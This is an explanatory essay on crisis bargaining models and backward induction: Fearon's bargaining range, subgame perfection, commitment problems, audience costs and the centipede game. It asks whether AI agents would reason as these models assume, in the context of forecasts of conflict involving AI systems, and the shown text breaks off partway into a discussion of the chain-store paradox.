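# Whether AI agents would reason by backward induction, as crisis bargaining models assume

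## Crisis bargaining models and backward induction

Crisis bargaining models are games that political scientists use to explain war. Two sides dispute something they could divide, such as territory. They can settle by making offers, or either side can fight, at some loss to itself. Theorists usually predict what the two sides will do by backward induction. They work out what each side would do at the last decision, if the dispute got that far, then the best choice one step earlier given that, and so on back to the opening move. Predictions made this way hold for players who reason by backward induction, or at least behave as though they did.

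Political scientists built these models for states, and writers on AI safety have since applied them to AI agents, programs that pursue goals by taking their own actions. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, used one to argue that there is a significant chance of war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applied a classification of the causes of war from the same literature to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities or better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also cites this literature, in support of its warning that high stakes may put AI agents under extreme pressure to defect against one another, which makes trust harder to establish and could lead to conflict. How credible these forecasts are depends partly on whether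 AI agents would reason as the models assume.

One view is that capable AI agents will reason by backward induction, because an agent that ignores what will be rational later gives up something it could have had. Another is that language models, which most of today's agents run on, do not carry out this reasoning reliably. A third is that an ideal agent would depart from backward induction on purpose, choosing a whole policy in advance and keeping to it even where another act would give a better result at the time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) allows for such agents by letting each side bind itself to a bargaining procedure, or even to a particular decision theory, before the bargaining starts.

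### Why costly war is a puzzle

These writers take their bargaining model from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon observed that wars recur even though they are costly. One explanation is that leaders are irrational, and another is that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether leaders who weigh the costs properly could still end up fighting.

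Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to say what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to adopt it without fighting. Many scholars had thought they could easily explain war by saying that it breaks out when each side expects to gain more from it than it loses. Fearon objects that this leaves out the option of settling without a war.

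There is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. Let x be A's share of the disputed good, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p, and war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any settlement with x above p − a. B prefers any settlement with 1 − x above 1 − p − b, which is the same as x below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer every x between p − a and p + b to fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, equals their combined losses from war.

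Suppose the good is worth 1, A would win with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, which adds up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is there for the two to share if they can avoid fighting, and A's share can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. (The costs here are relative to the stakes. A state that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war in this sense even if it expects few casualties.)

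Fearon's result requires three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that one exists, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither side likes to gamble for its own sake; risk aversion only widens the range. Third, the good is divisible. Fearon defended this last assumption, which looks the weakest, by pointing out that states disputing something indivisible, such as a throne, can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

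The bargaining range follows from what the two sides want and what they would lose by fighting, so it does not depend on whether they reason by backward induction. How they reason matters for explaining which division they will reach, or why they might fail to reach one within the range. Fearon's main explanations for such failures were private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

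### The one-offer game

The simplest game that uses the bargaining range has two moves. A demands a share of the good. B sees the demand and either accepts it or fights. Fearon used a game of this form, in which A seizes some territory and B decides whether to accept the loss.

A game tree shows who moves when, what each player can choose, what each knows at that moment, and what everyone gets at the end of every path. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the tree. A's strategy is a single number, its demand, while B's has to be a rule that covers every demand A might make, including those A never makes. The whole argument about threats depends on this requirement.

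Backward induction solves the game from the end, starting with B's response. If B accepts a demand of x, it keeps 1 − x, and if it fights, it gets 0.3, so it should accept any demand up to 0.7. At exactly 0.7 B is indifferent, but theorists assume it accepts, because otherwise A would ask for slightly less. A can foresee B's response. A demand above 0.7 leads to war, which is worth only 0.5 to A, and a demand below 0.7 gets A less than B would have conceded. So A demands 0.7, B accepts, and there is no war. A gets everything saved by avoiding war, and B gets only what it would have got from fighting, because A makes the only offer.

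B might try to get more by threatening to refuse any share below 0.45. If A takes this threat as given, its best demand is 0.55, because demanding more leads to war, which gives A only 0.5, and demanding less gives A a smaller share. B accepts 0.45 because fighting would give it only 0.3. Neither can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium gives B 50% more than the backward induction solution does.

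The problem is that A never tests B's threat. If A offered 0.4, B could accept it or fight for an expected 0.3, so carrying out the threat would leave B 0.1 worse off. A threat is credible if carrying it out would be the best choice for the side that made it when the time came. B's threat is therefore not credible for any offer between 0.3 and 0.45.

Game theorists exclude it with a stricter kind of equilibrium, which Slantchev (2014) credits to Reinhard Selten in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. A subgame is a part of the tree that is a complete game by itself, such as the part that begins when B faces an offer of 0.4. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. Fighting after an offer of 0.4 is a mistake for B, so no subgame perfect equilibrium can include a strategy that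 calls for it. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the one-offer game, A demands 0.7.

Subgame perfection rules out many outcomes that Nash equilibrium allows. B could have set its threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, not just at 0.45, and A's best reply would have been to meet it, so every division in the bargaining range is a Nash equilibrium outcome. War can be one too. Suppose A demands the whole good and B plans to refuse every offer. B would rather fight than get nothing, and A cannot do better by asking for less because B will fight regardless. They fight with the entire bargaining range open to them, yet each is playing a best reply to the other. Subgame perfection excludes this war by requiring B to accept an offer better than fighting if it ever got one. In Fearon's proof, the rule that B fights exactly when it does better by fighting is "immediately implied by subgame perfection."

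### Threats further down the tree

Subgame perfection, the stricter standard, removes a threat in the one-offer game and leaves peace in place, but it can also remove a threat that keeps the peace. Robert Powell's appendix on the theory of nuclear deterrence, *Some introductory notes on game theory*, gives a Cold War example. The Soviet Union decides whether to challenge the status quo. If it does, the United States can launch a massive nuclear attack, which gives both sides −10, or submit, which gives the United States −8 and the Soviet Union 8. In one Nash equilibrium, the threat of attack deters the challenge and both sides get 0. But once challenged, the United States does better by submitting than by attacking, so subgame perfection leaves only the equilibrium in which the Soviet Union challenges and the United States submits.

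With more moves, the players have to look further ahead. Slantchev described backward induction as a way to "look forward and reason backward," and applied it to a game with three decisions. The challenger first decides whether to escalate. If it does, the defender can resist or capitulate. If the defender resists, the challenger must attack or back down. Both get 0 if the challenger doesn't escalate. If the defender capitulates, the challenger gets 10 and the defender gets −10. If the challenger backs down, it gets −10 and the defender gets 10.

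A weak challenger gets −12 from attacking and −10 from backing down, so it would back down at the last decision. The defender, foreseeing this, would resist and get 10. The challenger foresees that resistance and does not escalate. A tough challenger gets only −1 from attacking, and the defender would get −15. This challenger would attack if resisted, so the defender would capitulate, and the challenger escalates and wins.

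No attack takes place in either version, but the opening move depends on what the challenger would do at a decision that is never reached. Slantchev found the same three equilibria for the weak challenger and the tough one (leaving out those in which players randomise), so Nash equilibrium does not distinguish the two cases. An agent that looked only at the next step would have the same problem, because the two games differ only at the last step.

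Subgame perfection can fail to rule out an empty threat when a player cannot observe an earlier move. In another of Powell's examples, the United States cannot tell whether it faces a limited or an unlimited challenge. Attacking is worse than submitting in both cases, but subgame perfection does not rule out the threat to attack. No subgame begins at that decision, because the uncertainty links the parts of the tree that follow the two challenges. Fearon's proofs use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, one of the extensions theorists developed to close this gap. It keeps the principle that nobody should benefit from planning a move they would not want to make when the moment arrived.

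### Computing, acting and expecting

The assumption that AI agents reason by backward induction may mean that they can compute the solution, that they act on it, or that they expect the other side to do the same. An agent can do one of these without the others.

To solve the one-offer game by backward induction, B has to compare two numbers. A has to work out B's comparison and then make its own, and Slantchev's challenger has to reason one step further. A test of this ability must give the agent a known end point to reason back from, and many tests don't. In the baseline version of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for instance, two language models choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the prompt tells them that the number of periods is unknown. Their choices may reveal a good deal about trust and fear, but they don't test backward induction, because the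 models have no known last period to start from.

B may see that 0.4 is more than 0.3 and still fight. This departs from backward induction only if B loses 0.1 by its own accounting and accepts the loss. If B enjoys harming A, war is worth more than 0.3 to it, and backward induction still applies with the higher value. Clifton and colleagues treat spite this way, as a preference that reduces the agent's loss from conflict. The third answer recommends a real departure in some cases. An agent that follows a policy does the arithmetic and refuses anyway, because being the kind of agent that refuses has got it better offers.

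An agent's fluency in discussing strategy does not establish how it will act. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested leading language models in simulated nuclear crises and found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. This is good evidence that the models have the relevant concepts, but it does not show whether they chose the moves that backward induction would select.

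Goldstein is fairly open about what he argues for and what he assumes. He defines strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and use those predictions in planning. He argues that AI systems are acquiring this ability, citing evidence about planning and GPT-4's scores on tests of understanding other minds. This evidence concerns only ability, and he assumes that the parties will by and large act rationally. He defends that assumption by calling the analysis a worst case: war may come even if both sides play their best strategies.

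The easiest part of backward induction to overlook is forming an expectation about what the other player will do, because the textbook solution does not treat it as a separate step. Slantchev's notes go directly from what one player would do to what the other should believe about it. But A's demand of 0.7 is a good idea only if B will accept 0.3. Suppose B says it will refuse anything below 0.45, and A thinks there is a probability q that B means it. Demanding 0.7 then brings A 0.7 with probability 1 − q and war, worth 0.5, with probability q, for an average of 0.7 − 0.2q. Demanding 0.55 brings 0.55 for certain, so A should moderate its demand only if q is above 0.75. If q is lower, A demands 0.7, and if B did mean it, they fight, although both knew the odds and costs of war all along. Expectations are already nested in Slantchev's three-move game, where the weak challenger does not challenge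 because it expects the defender to expect it to back down.

Rationality also doesn't guarantee that such expectations are right. Clifton and colleagues note that agents can each maximise their expected payoff without being in equilibrium. In their example, the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each rationally keeps going because they think the other is likely enough to swerve. DiGiovanni goes further and drops the equilibrium assumption from his model of AI bargaining.

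How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether the theory predicts what people do. Fearon could largely set aside the second question. He wanted to explain clearly how war is possible between fully rational states, partly so that others could then measure what irrationality adds, and such an ideal case is useful even if no real government matches it. Someone who uses the same model to forecast what AI agents will do cannot set that question aside. The forecast of a peaceful settlement at 0.7 holds only if A can work out B's reply and trusts that conclusion, and B accepts 0.3 when A offers it.

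## Which predictions of war depend on backward induction

Some predictions of crisis bargaining models require far more foresight than others. A simple measure of this foresight is the number of later decisions a side has to predict before it can choose well. In the one-offer game, A has to predict only B's reply, and B has no later decision to predict. Some predictions of war hold in every Nash equilibrium. Others depend on subgame perfection, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out, and they disappear if the players can rely on such threats.

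### Results that need no foresight

A bargaining range can exist without anyone predicting anything. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended this point to goods that cannot be divided. Both sides would rather draw lots with the same odds as a war than fight, but the loser of the draw may then go to war anyway. Powell concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

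An advantage to striking first can cause war with just as little foresight, because each side only has to compare the settlement with what it would get by attacking today. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A will accept a settlement only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon showed that this happens whenever the gap between A's two chances of winning exceeds the combined costs of war.

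Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages have often been this large. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of stable settlements and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

### Private information

Now suppose that B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A still wins with probability 0.6 and loses 0.1 by fighting. A low-cost B accepts any demand up to 0.7, as in the one-offer game. War is worth 0.1 to a high-cost B, so it accepts any demand up to 0.9. A can demand 0.7, which B is sure to accept, or demand 0.9, which leads to war if B's cost is low.

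Theorists solve games like this with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs about whatever that player cannot observe. Each strategy must be best from every decision onward, given the beliefs. The beliefs must follow from the other side's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, wherever the rule applies.

Let h be the probability that B has the high cost. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 with probability h and otherwise goes to war, which is worth 0.5 to it. Its expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.4h, which exceeds the 0.7 it could get without risking war when h is above 0.5. If h is 0.6, A demands 0.9, expects 0.74, and goes to war 40% of the time. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) gives the general threshold. A takes the risk when h exceeds (cL + cA)/(cH + cA),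 where cL and cH are B's two possible costs and cA is A's. The lower A's own cost, the lower this threshold. Fearon proved a similar result for a continuous range of costs, where some risk of war always remains if A's cost is small enough.

A has to predict only one decision here, but for both kinds of B. The war also depends on subgame perfection. A demands 0.9 because it knows that a high-cost B would give in. If A believed that even a high-cost B would refuse anything above 0.7, it would demand 0.7 and there would be no war. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a threat that a high-cost B would not want to carry out.

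A would learn nothing by asking B what its costs are, because both kinds of B want A to demand less and so both would claim to have low costs. Fearon proved that, as long as A does not randomise, it makes the same demand whatever B announces. He gave an example from July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

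A also learns about B from its reply. In the example, a B that accepts 0.9 has shown that its costs are high. Fey and colleagues let A withdraw an accepted offer and make a new demand, and found that the outcome did not change. A has already asked for the most that a high-cost B would concede, so it cannot use the new information. The outcome can change if A can respond to a refusal with another offer instead of war. Agreement may then come late, because A can weaken B's position by delaying the war that B would fall back on. This effect fades as the two sides lose less by waiting.

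### Shifting power

Private information explains some wars better than others. Powell pointed out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know a good deal about each other. He also thought private information was an odd explanation for the war that began in 1939, because Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have complete information.

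Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a good worth 1 in each of two periods, and neither discounts the future. In each period A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the good in that period and any later one, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. A is growing stronger, and would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second.

Backward induction starts with the second period. Fighting then would give B a 0.2 chance of a prize worth 1, less the cost of 0.1, which comes to 0.1. B therefore accepts any share of at least 0.1, and A demands the other 0.9. In the first period, A can offer B at most the whole good, worth 1, so waiting gives B at most 1.1 over the two periods. Fighting in the first period gives B a 0.7 chance of a prize worth 2, less the cost of 0.1, which comes to 1.3, so B attacks even if A offers it the whole good.

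Both sides would have preferred a deal to the war, which gives A 0.5 and B 1.3. If B took the whole good in the first period and 0.4 in the second, A would get 0.6 and B 1.4. The deal fails because A would demand 0.9 in the second period, and B would accept. To foresee this, B has to predict both A's second demand and its own reply.

Fearon's version of the argument has infinitely many periods. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period, then rises to p2 in the second and stays there. A payoff one period later is worth a fraction δ as much, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. War costs B a one-time amount, cB.

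From the second period on, fighting is worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB to B. A demands just enough to make B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which comes to p2 + cB(1 − δ) in each period. If B gets the whole good in the first period, the most it can expect from waiting is therefore

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].

Fighting at once is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.

B attacks if fighting is worth more. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

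δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9 and the same chances of winning as before, the left side is 0.42. If war costs B as much as the whole good is worth in one period, the right side is 0.01. Fighting at once is then worth 6 to B, and waiting is worth at most 1.9. Although the game never ends, B only needs to work out what fighting in the second period would bring, because A will always leave B with exactly that much.

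B attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, in Fearon's words, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon used this logic to explain part of Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise. Fearon also observed that B has a commitment problem of its own. If B could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting A's larger demands, it would not need to fight in the first.

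The right side of Fearon's condition is so small partly because of how he counted the cost of war. B bears this cost once but may enjoy the prize forever, so if the players are very patient, almost any rise in A's power is enough to meet the condition. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later period. With very patient players, A's chance of winning then has to rise by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the prize. This condition is much harder to meet, and Powell has suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain war in this way.

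Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that constrain their successors. In each, one side can use force now to secure a share of the future, but its ability to do so is about to decline. Peace becomes impossible when the amount the declining side can secure today plus the discounted value of what the rising side can secure in the next period exceeds the total to be shared.

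Powell proved that under this condition no Nash equilibrium is efficient, whether or not it is subgame perfect. The two-period example just misses the condition, because the 1.3 that B can secure by fighting now and the 0.7 that A can secure in the second period add up to exactly the 2 available. A peaceful Nash equilibrium therefore exists, in which A gives B the whole good in the first period and 0.3 in the second, and B threatens to fight if it gets any less. But in the second period B would rather accept 0.1 or more than fight, so subgame perfection rules out its threat to fight then, and no peaceful equilibrium remains.

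In this example, the role of backward induction depends on A's later chance of winning. If that chance is below 0.6, A can offer B enough to keep the peace. Between 0.6 and 0.8, backward induction predicts war, but B would not need to attack now if A believed B's threat to fight later. Above 0.8, even a believed threat cannot guarantee peace, because A would rather fight in the second period than concede what B needs. B still has to look ahead in this case, but only to what A could secure by force.

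A shift in power does not always lead to war, even when each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which A becomes stronger as it gains territory. If its strength grows smoothly, the two sides never fight. A keeps asking for a little more, each time demanding the most that B will concede without fighting. War can break out if a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make A much stronger. B again needs to look only one round ahead, because the next demand will leave it exactly as well off as fighting in that round would.

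In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this account of war is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. In the two-period example, fighting solves the problem by assumption, since the winner takes everything that remains. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs might avoid the problem without fighting by building a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. They add that early in a competition between AI systems, an agent might fall dangerously behind while building one.

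### Alternating offers

So far A has made every offer. Suppose instead that the two sides take turns. A proposes a division, B accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round, and so on, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay reduces the value of the good to a fraction δ of what it was. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game of this kind in 1982. As Powell notes, it has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, in which B accepts A's first offer.

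Let v be the share that a side gets when it is its turn to propose. A side that refuses an offer can propose in the next round and get v, which is worth δv today. The proposer therefore offers δv and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, which gives v = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other side about 0.47. They agree at once because both know what they would get by waiting, and delay only reduces the total value they can divide.

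Strictly speaking, backward induction cannot solve this game, because there is no last round to start from. An agent could instead solve it in one line by noticing that every round poses the same problem. An agent that looked only a few rounds ahead could badly misjudge what to ask for. The proposer would get everything if the game had one round, 0.1 if it had two, 0.91 if it had three, and about 0.18 if it had four. The proposer's share stays within 0.01 of the true value only once the game has at least 38 rounds.

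Immediate agreement also depends on what the two sides can do to each other while they bargain. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) modelled war as a costly form of bargaining and found equilibria in which fully informed states fight, even though peace is also an equilibrium. Powell considers this a weak explanation of war, since both sides would be better off in the peaceful equilibrium and the model gives no strong reason why they would fight instead. Multiple equilibria are still a problem for forecasting with such a model, because backward induction does not determine which one the players will reach.

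### Public threats

In the one-offer game, B could not profit from threatening to refuse any share below 0.45, because fighting was worth only 0.3 to it. A leader can make such a threat credible by issuing it in public, if voters or allies would punish a retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

Suppose B makes the threat publicly and loses 0.15 if it then accepts less than 0.45. A share of 0.4 is now worth only 0.25 to B, so B would rather fight. A can foresee this and demands 0.55 instead of 0.7. B gets 0.45 and never incurs the 0.15 audience cost. The threat works because it changes what is best for B later, so subgame perfection no longer rules it out. Before making the threat, B has to predict both A's demand and its own reply.

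The threat helps only if A follows the same reasoning. If A overlooks the audience cost and demands 0.7, B fights, although B would have accepted the remaining 0.3 without the public threat.

Uncertainty about the audience cost can have a similar effect. *A General Framework for International Conflict under Incomplete Information* (2020) replaces the fixed audience costs of earlier models with probability distributions. In the example, suppose B's audience cost might be only 0.05 instead of 0.15. With the lower cost, B would accept 0.35, so A could demand 0.65, but this would lead to war if the cost was actually 0.15. A does better on average by taking that risk if it thinks the probability of the lower cost is more than one third.

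Fearon treated audience costs as one of several costly signals, along with mobilising troops, building weapons and signing alliances. A signal reveals B's resolve only if a less determined B would be unwilling to send it. A less determined state is unlikely to take actions that carry a real risk of war, so a determined state may choose them to show its resolve. Costly signals therefore do not generally remove the risk of war that private information creates, and they may increase it. Domestic audience costs also require that someone can punish the leader, so a perfectly secure leader has to rely on other means, such as reputation, expensive preparations or limited fighting.

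### Results that do not depend on the order of moves

Backward induction requires a definite order of moves, but a real crisis has no agreed rules about who makes offers or when bargaining ends. Small changes to a model's rules can overturn its results. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay) therefore looks for conclusions that hold under any bargaining procedure in which each side can always fight instead of settling.

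The revelation principle, a result from economics, makes it possible to test whether any bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a simpler game with the same outcomes, in which each side reports its private information and does best by telling the truth. If no such game can guarantee peace, no procedure can. This argument uses only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each side plays a best reply given what it knows privately, so it does not require the players to reason backward or rule out empty threats.

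The result depends on what the two sides are uncertain about. If they know the odds of victory but not each other's costs, some procedures guarantee peace, such as agreeing to divide the good in proportion to their chances of winning. If A's chance is 0.6, A gets 0.6 of the good and B gets 0.4, and each does better than in a war, whatever its costs. The risk of war in the earlier private-information example is therefore avoidable. It arises because A can make a single final demand and a high-cost B cannot credibly refuse it.

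Uncertainty about military strength is harder to overcome. Suppose that A's chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and only B knows which. War costs each side 0.1. A strong B would get 0.7 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. A weak B would claim to be strong if that brought a better settlement, so a procedure that always avoids war has to give both kinds of B the same expected share, at least 0.7. That leaves A with at most 0.3, but A expects 0.4 from war and would rather fight, so no procedure can guarantee peace. If war cost each side 0.2, a strong B would settle for 0.6 and A would expect only 0.3 from fighting, so they could agree. Fey and Ramsay proved more generally that when two sides have private information about their strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure leaves some chance of war.

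The conclusion applies only to information that stays private. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs might be able to let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what they need to reach a deal. If that worked, the agents could reveal their strength without revealing everything else about themselves.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, found a cause of conflict that requires no uncertainty about strength or costs. One player, the claimant, takes some amount of a disputed good, and the other player sees only roughly how much. For example, a state might build an installation on a contested island, and its rival might be unable to tell whether it is civilian or military. The rival then has to accept the claim or fight over it.

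In the one-offer game, the last player knows exactly what it is accepting, so its choice does not depend on a guess about the other side. Here it has to judge what the claimant has probably done. If it accepted every claim, the claimant would take too much. In the most peaceful equilibrium, the claimant takes exactly what the two sides save by not fighting, and the other player accepts unless the claim looks too large. The claim sometimes looks too large by chance, and then they fight.

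How often the two sides fight depends on how clearly the second player sees the claim. Suppose the second player's errors in observing it follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is half of what the two sides save by not fighting, Wolitzky's equilibrium condition implies conflict about 30% of the time. The rate falls to about 4.5% if the standard deviation is a tenth of that saving, and to 0.3% if it is a hundredth. With perfect observation, conflict disappears and the outcome is the same as in the one-offer game. Announcing a modest claim does not help, because the other side has no reason to believe it.

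Wolitzky's result needs only Nash equilibrium. Any observation could follow any claim, so the second player might have to carry out any part of its plan. In equilibrium, that plan therefore can't include a threat the player wouldn't want to carry out. The claimant still has to predict one later decision, and both players need correct expectations of each other.

The table compares the results by how much foresight the deciding side needs and whether they depend on ruling out empty threats.

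| Result | Later decisions to predict | Depends on ruling out empty threats? |
|---|---|---|
| A bargaining range exists | None | No |
| A large first-strike advantage prevents a stable settlement | None | No |
| Uncertainty about B's costs leads A to risk war | One: B's reply | Yes |
| A moderate shift in power leads to preventive war | Two: A's later demand and B's reply | Yes |
| A very large shift in power makes peace impossible to guarantee | Only what A could later secure by force | No |
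| Alternating offers bring immediate agreement | All later rounds, or one repeating pattern | Yes |
| Audience costs make a threat credible | Two: A's demand and B's reply | Yes |
| Uncertainty about strength, with low costs of war, leaves a risk of war | Varies with the procedure | No |
| Unclear claims cause conflict | One: the reply to the claim | No |

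## The case that rational agents reason backward, and the dispute over it

The case for expecting AI agents to reason by backward induction starts from the idea that a rational agent does what is best for it at each decision. Other agents that know this can predict its later choices and plan around them. An agent that reasons in some other way gets less than it could have, and so loses ground to agents that reason backward. On this view, developers will therefore train agents to reason backward, and competition will eliminate those that don't. An agent that finds the calculation hard can hand it to a program that solves games.

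Critics dispute every part of this argument. Even the starting point looks doubtful if others can predict what an agent will do. In the one-offer game, B did better when A believed its empty threat. A defender of backward induction can reply that B gains from A's belief, while refusing an offer would only leave B worse off. But this reply assumes that A might believe the threat even though B would not carry it out. That is less likely if A can inspect B's code, which is one reason some theorists think ideal agents would choose whole policies instead.

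Game theorists have argued mostly about the next step, from an agent's being rational to what the others know about it.

### The centipede game and Aumann's theorem

Much of this argument concerns the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. The payoffs below, for a version with four decisions, come from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

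| How the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at decision 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B stops at decision 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A stops at decision 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B stops at decision 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B passes at decision 4 | 6 | 5 |

At decision 4, B gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so it stops. A can foresee this at decision 3, so it stops too, getting 4 instead of the 3 it would get by passing. The same reasoning leads B to stop at decision 2 and A to stop at decision 1. A gets 2 and B gets 1, although they would have got 6 and 5 if they had passed every time. This collapse of cooperation from the last move back to the first is called unravelling.

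The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players will reach the backward induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that all of them are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. The theorem covers games of perfect information, in which players move in turn and see every earlier move.

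Aumann set a low bar for rationality, which a player fails to meet only if it knows that another choice would bring it more. But the 1995 theorem applies this standard to every decision in the game, including those the player knows it will never face. After critics objected to this assumption, Aumann showed in 1998 that the result for the centipede game holds without it. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge, at the start, that both will choose rationally at the decisions they actually reach.

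The 1998 proof concerns the furthest point that play could reach under this assumption. Suppose it is decision 3, where A stops. At decision 2, B knows that play will go no further than decision 3, so it knows it would get 3 by passing and 4 by stopping. A rational B would stop there, so decision 3 cannot be the furthest point. The same reasoning excludes decisions 4 and 2. Only decision 1 is left, so A stops at once.

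### What a surprising move reveals

Suppose that A passes at decision 1. B's reason for stopping at decision 2 was that a rational A would stop at decision 3. But backward induction also predicted that A would stop at decision 1, and A passed. Pacuit and Roy, in lecture slides on a similar game, give two explanations B might consider. A may have made a mistake, or A may doubt that B is rational and expects A to be rational. In either case, rationality is no longer common knowledge, so B can no longer rely on the premise it used to predict A's next move.

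B might now reasonably expect A to pass again. If the probability of that is r, B's expected payoff is 6r + 3(1 − r) from passing and 4 from stopping, so B does better to pass if r is above one third. A can anticipate this. If A thinks the chance that B will answer a pass with a pass is more than one in three, A does better to pass at decision 1 and stop at decision 3, so its surprising move would be rational.

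The economist Ken Binmore raised this objection in 1987. He later wrote in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that theorists generally accept the main point, that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward induction strategies after a deviation. Philip Reny argued that in most such games, rationality cannot remain common knowledge at every decision. Cristina Bicchieri argued that the induction works if the players know only a limited amount about each other, but that full common knowledge leads to a contradiction once somebody deviates. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, traced the problem to how players respond to surprising information. Whether a choice is rational depends on the player's beliefs and on its policy for revising them, and two rational players can have different policies.

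Aumann considered the objection unsound, and pointed out that the 1998 proof avoids it anyway because it doesn't involve what players would do at decisions they don't reach. If rationality is common knowledge at the start of a centipede game, A stops immediately, so B never has to explain a surprising move. But in other games, Aumann still needed the stronger assumption about decisions that the players never reach.

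The proof also depends on a strict sense of "knowledge," in which a player can only know what is true. Aumann noted that being 100% confident is not enough. Suppose that in the four-decision game, B is certain at the start that A will stop at once. B then expects never to make a decision, so any plan seems as good as another. It plans to pass if it does get a turn, because it thinks a player strange enough to pass once would probably pass again. A has guessed this plan, so it passes, B passes, and A stops at decision 3 with 4 instead of 2. Both players are rational, and each was certain at the start that the other was, but they did not follow backward induction because B was wrong about what A would do.

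Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's opposite result can both be true in a single model. They differ over what it means for a player to be rational if it were to reach a certain decision. Roughly, Aumann asks whether the player's planned move is sensible given the beliefs it already has, while Stalnaker asks whether the move would be sensible given the beliefs it would have on reaching that decision, which may be different. Binmore moved some way towards Aumann in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), arguing that a suitable reinterpretation of knowledge can justify the theorem.

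The mathematics is therefore undisputed, but it supports a forecast about AI agents less than it first seems to. Aumann's condition is so demanding that two agents could be rational and completely confident in each other without meeting it. A defender of backward induction can take a more modest position. The induction needs each agent to expect rational choices at later decisions, whether or not earlier choices were rational. An agent that treats every surprise as an isolated slip will therefore keep reasoning backward whatever happens. This is sensible after one odd move by an opponent that sometimes makes random errors, but much less so after the opponent has passed five times in a row.

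### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Reinhard Selten, whose stricter equilibrium excludes empty threats, found a case in which he did not trust that equilibrium. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store makes 5 and the rival makes 1. If the rival opens a shop, the store can accept it, and each makes 2, or start a price war, and both make nothing.

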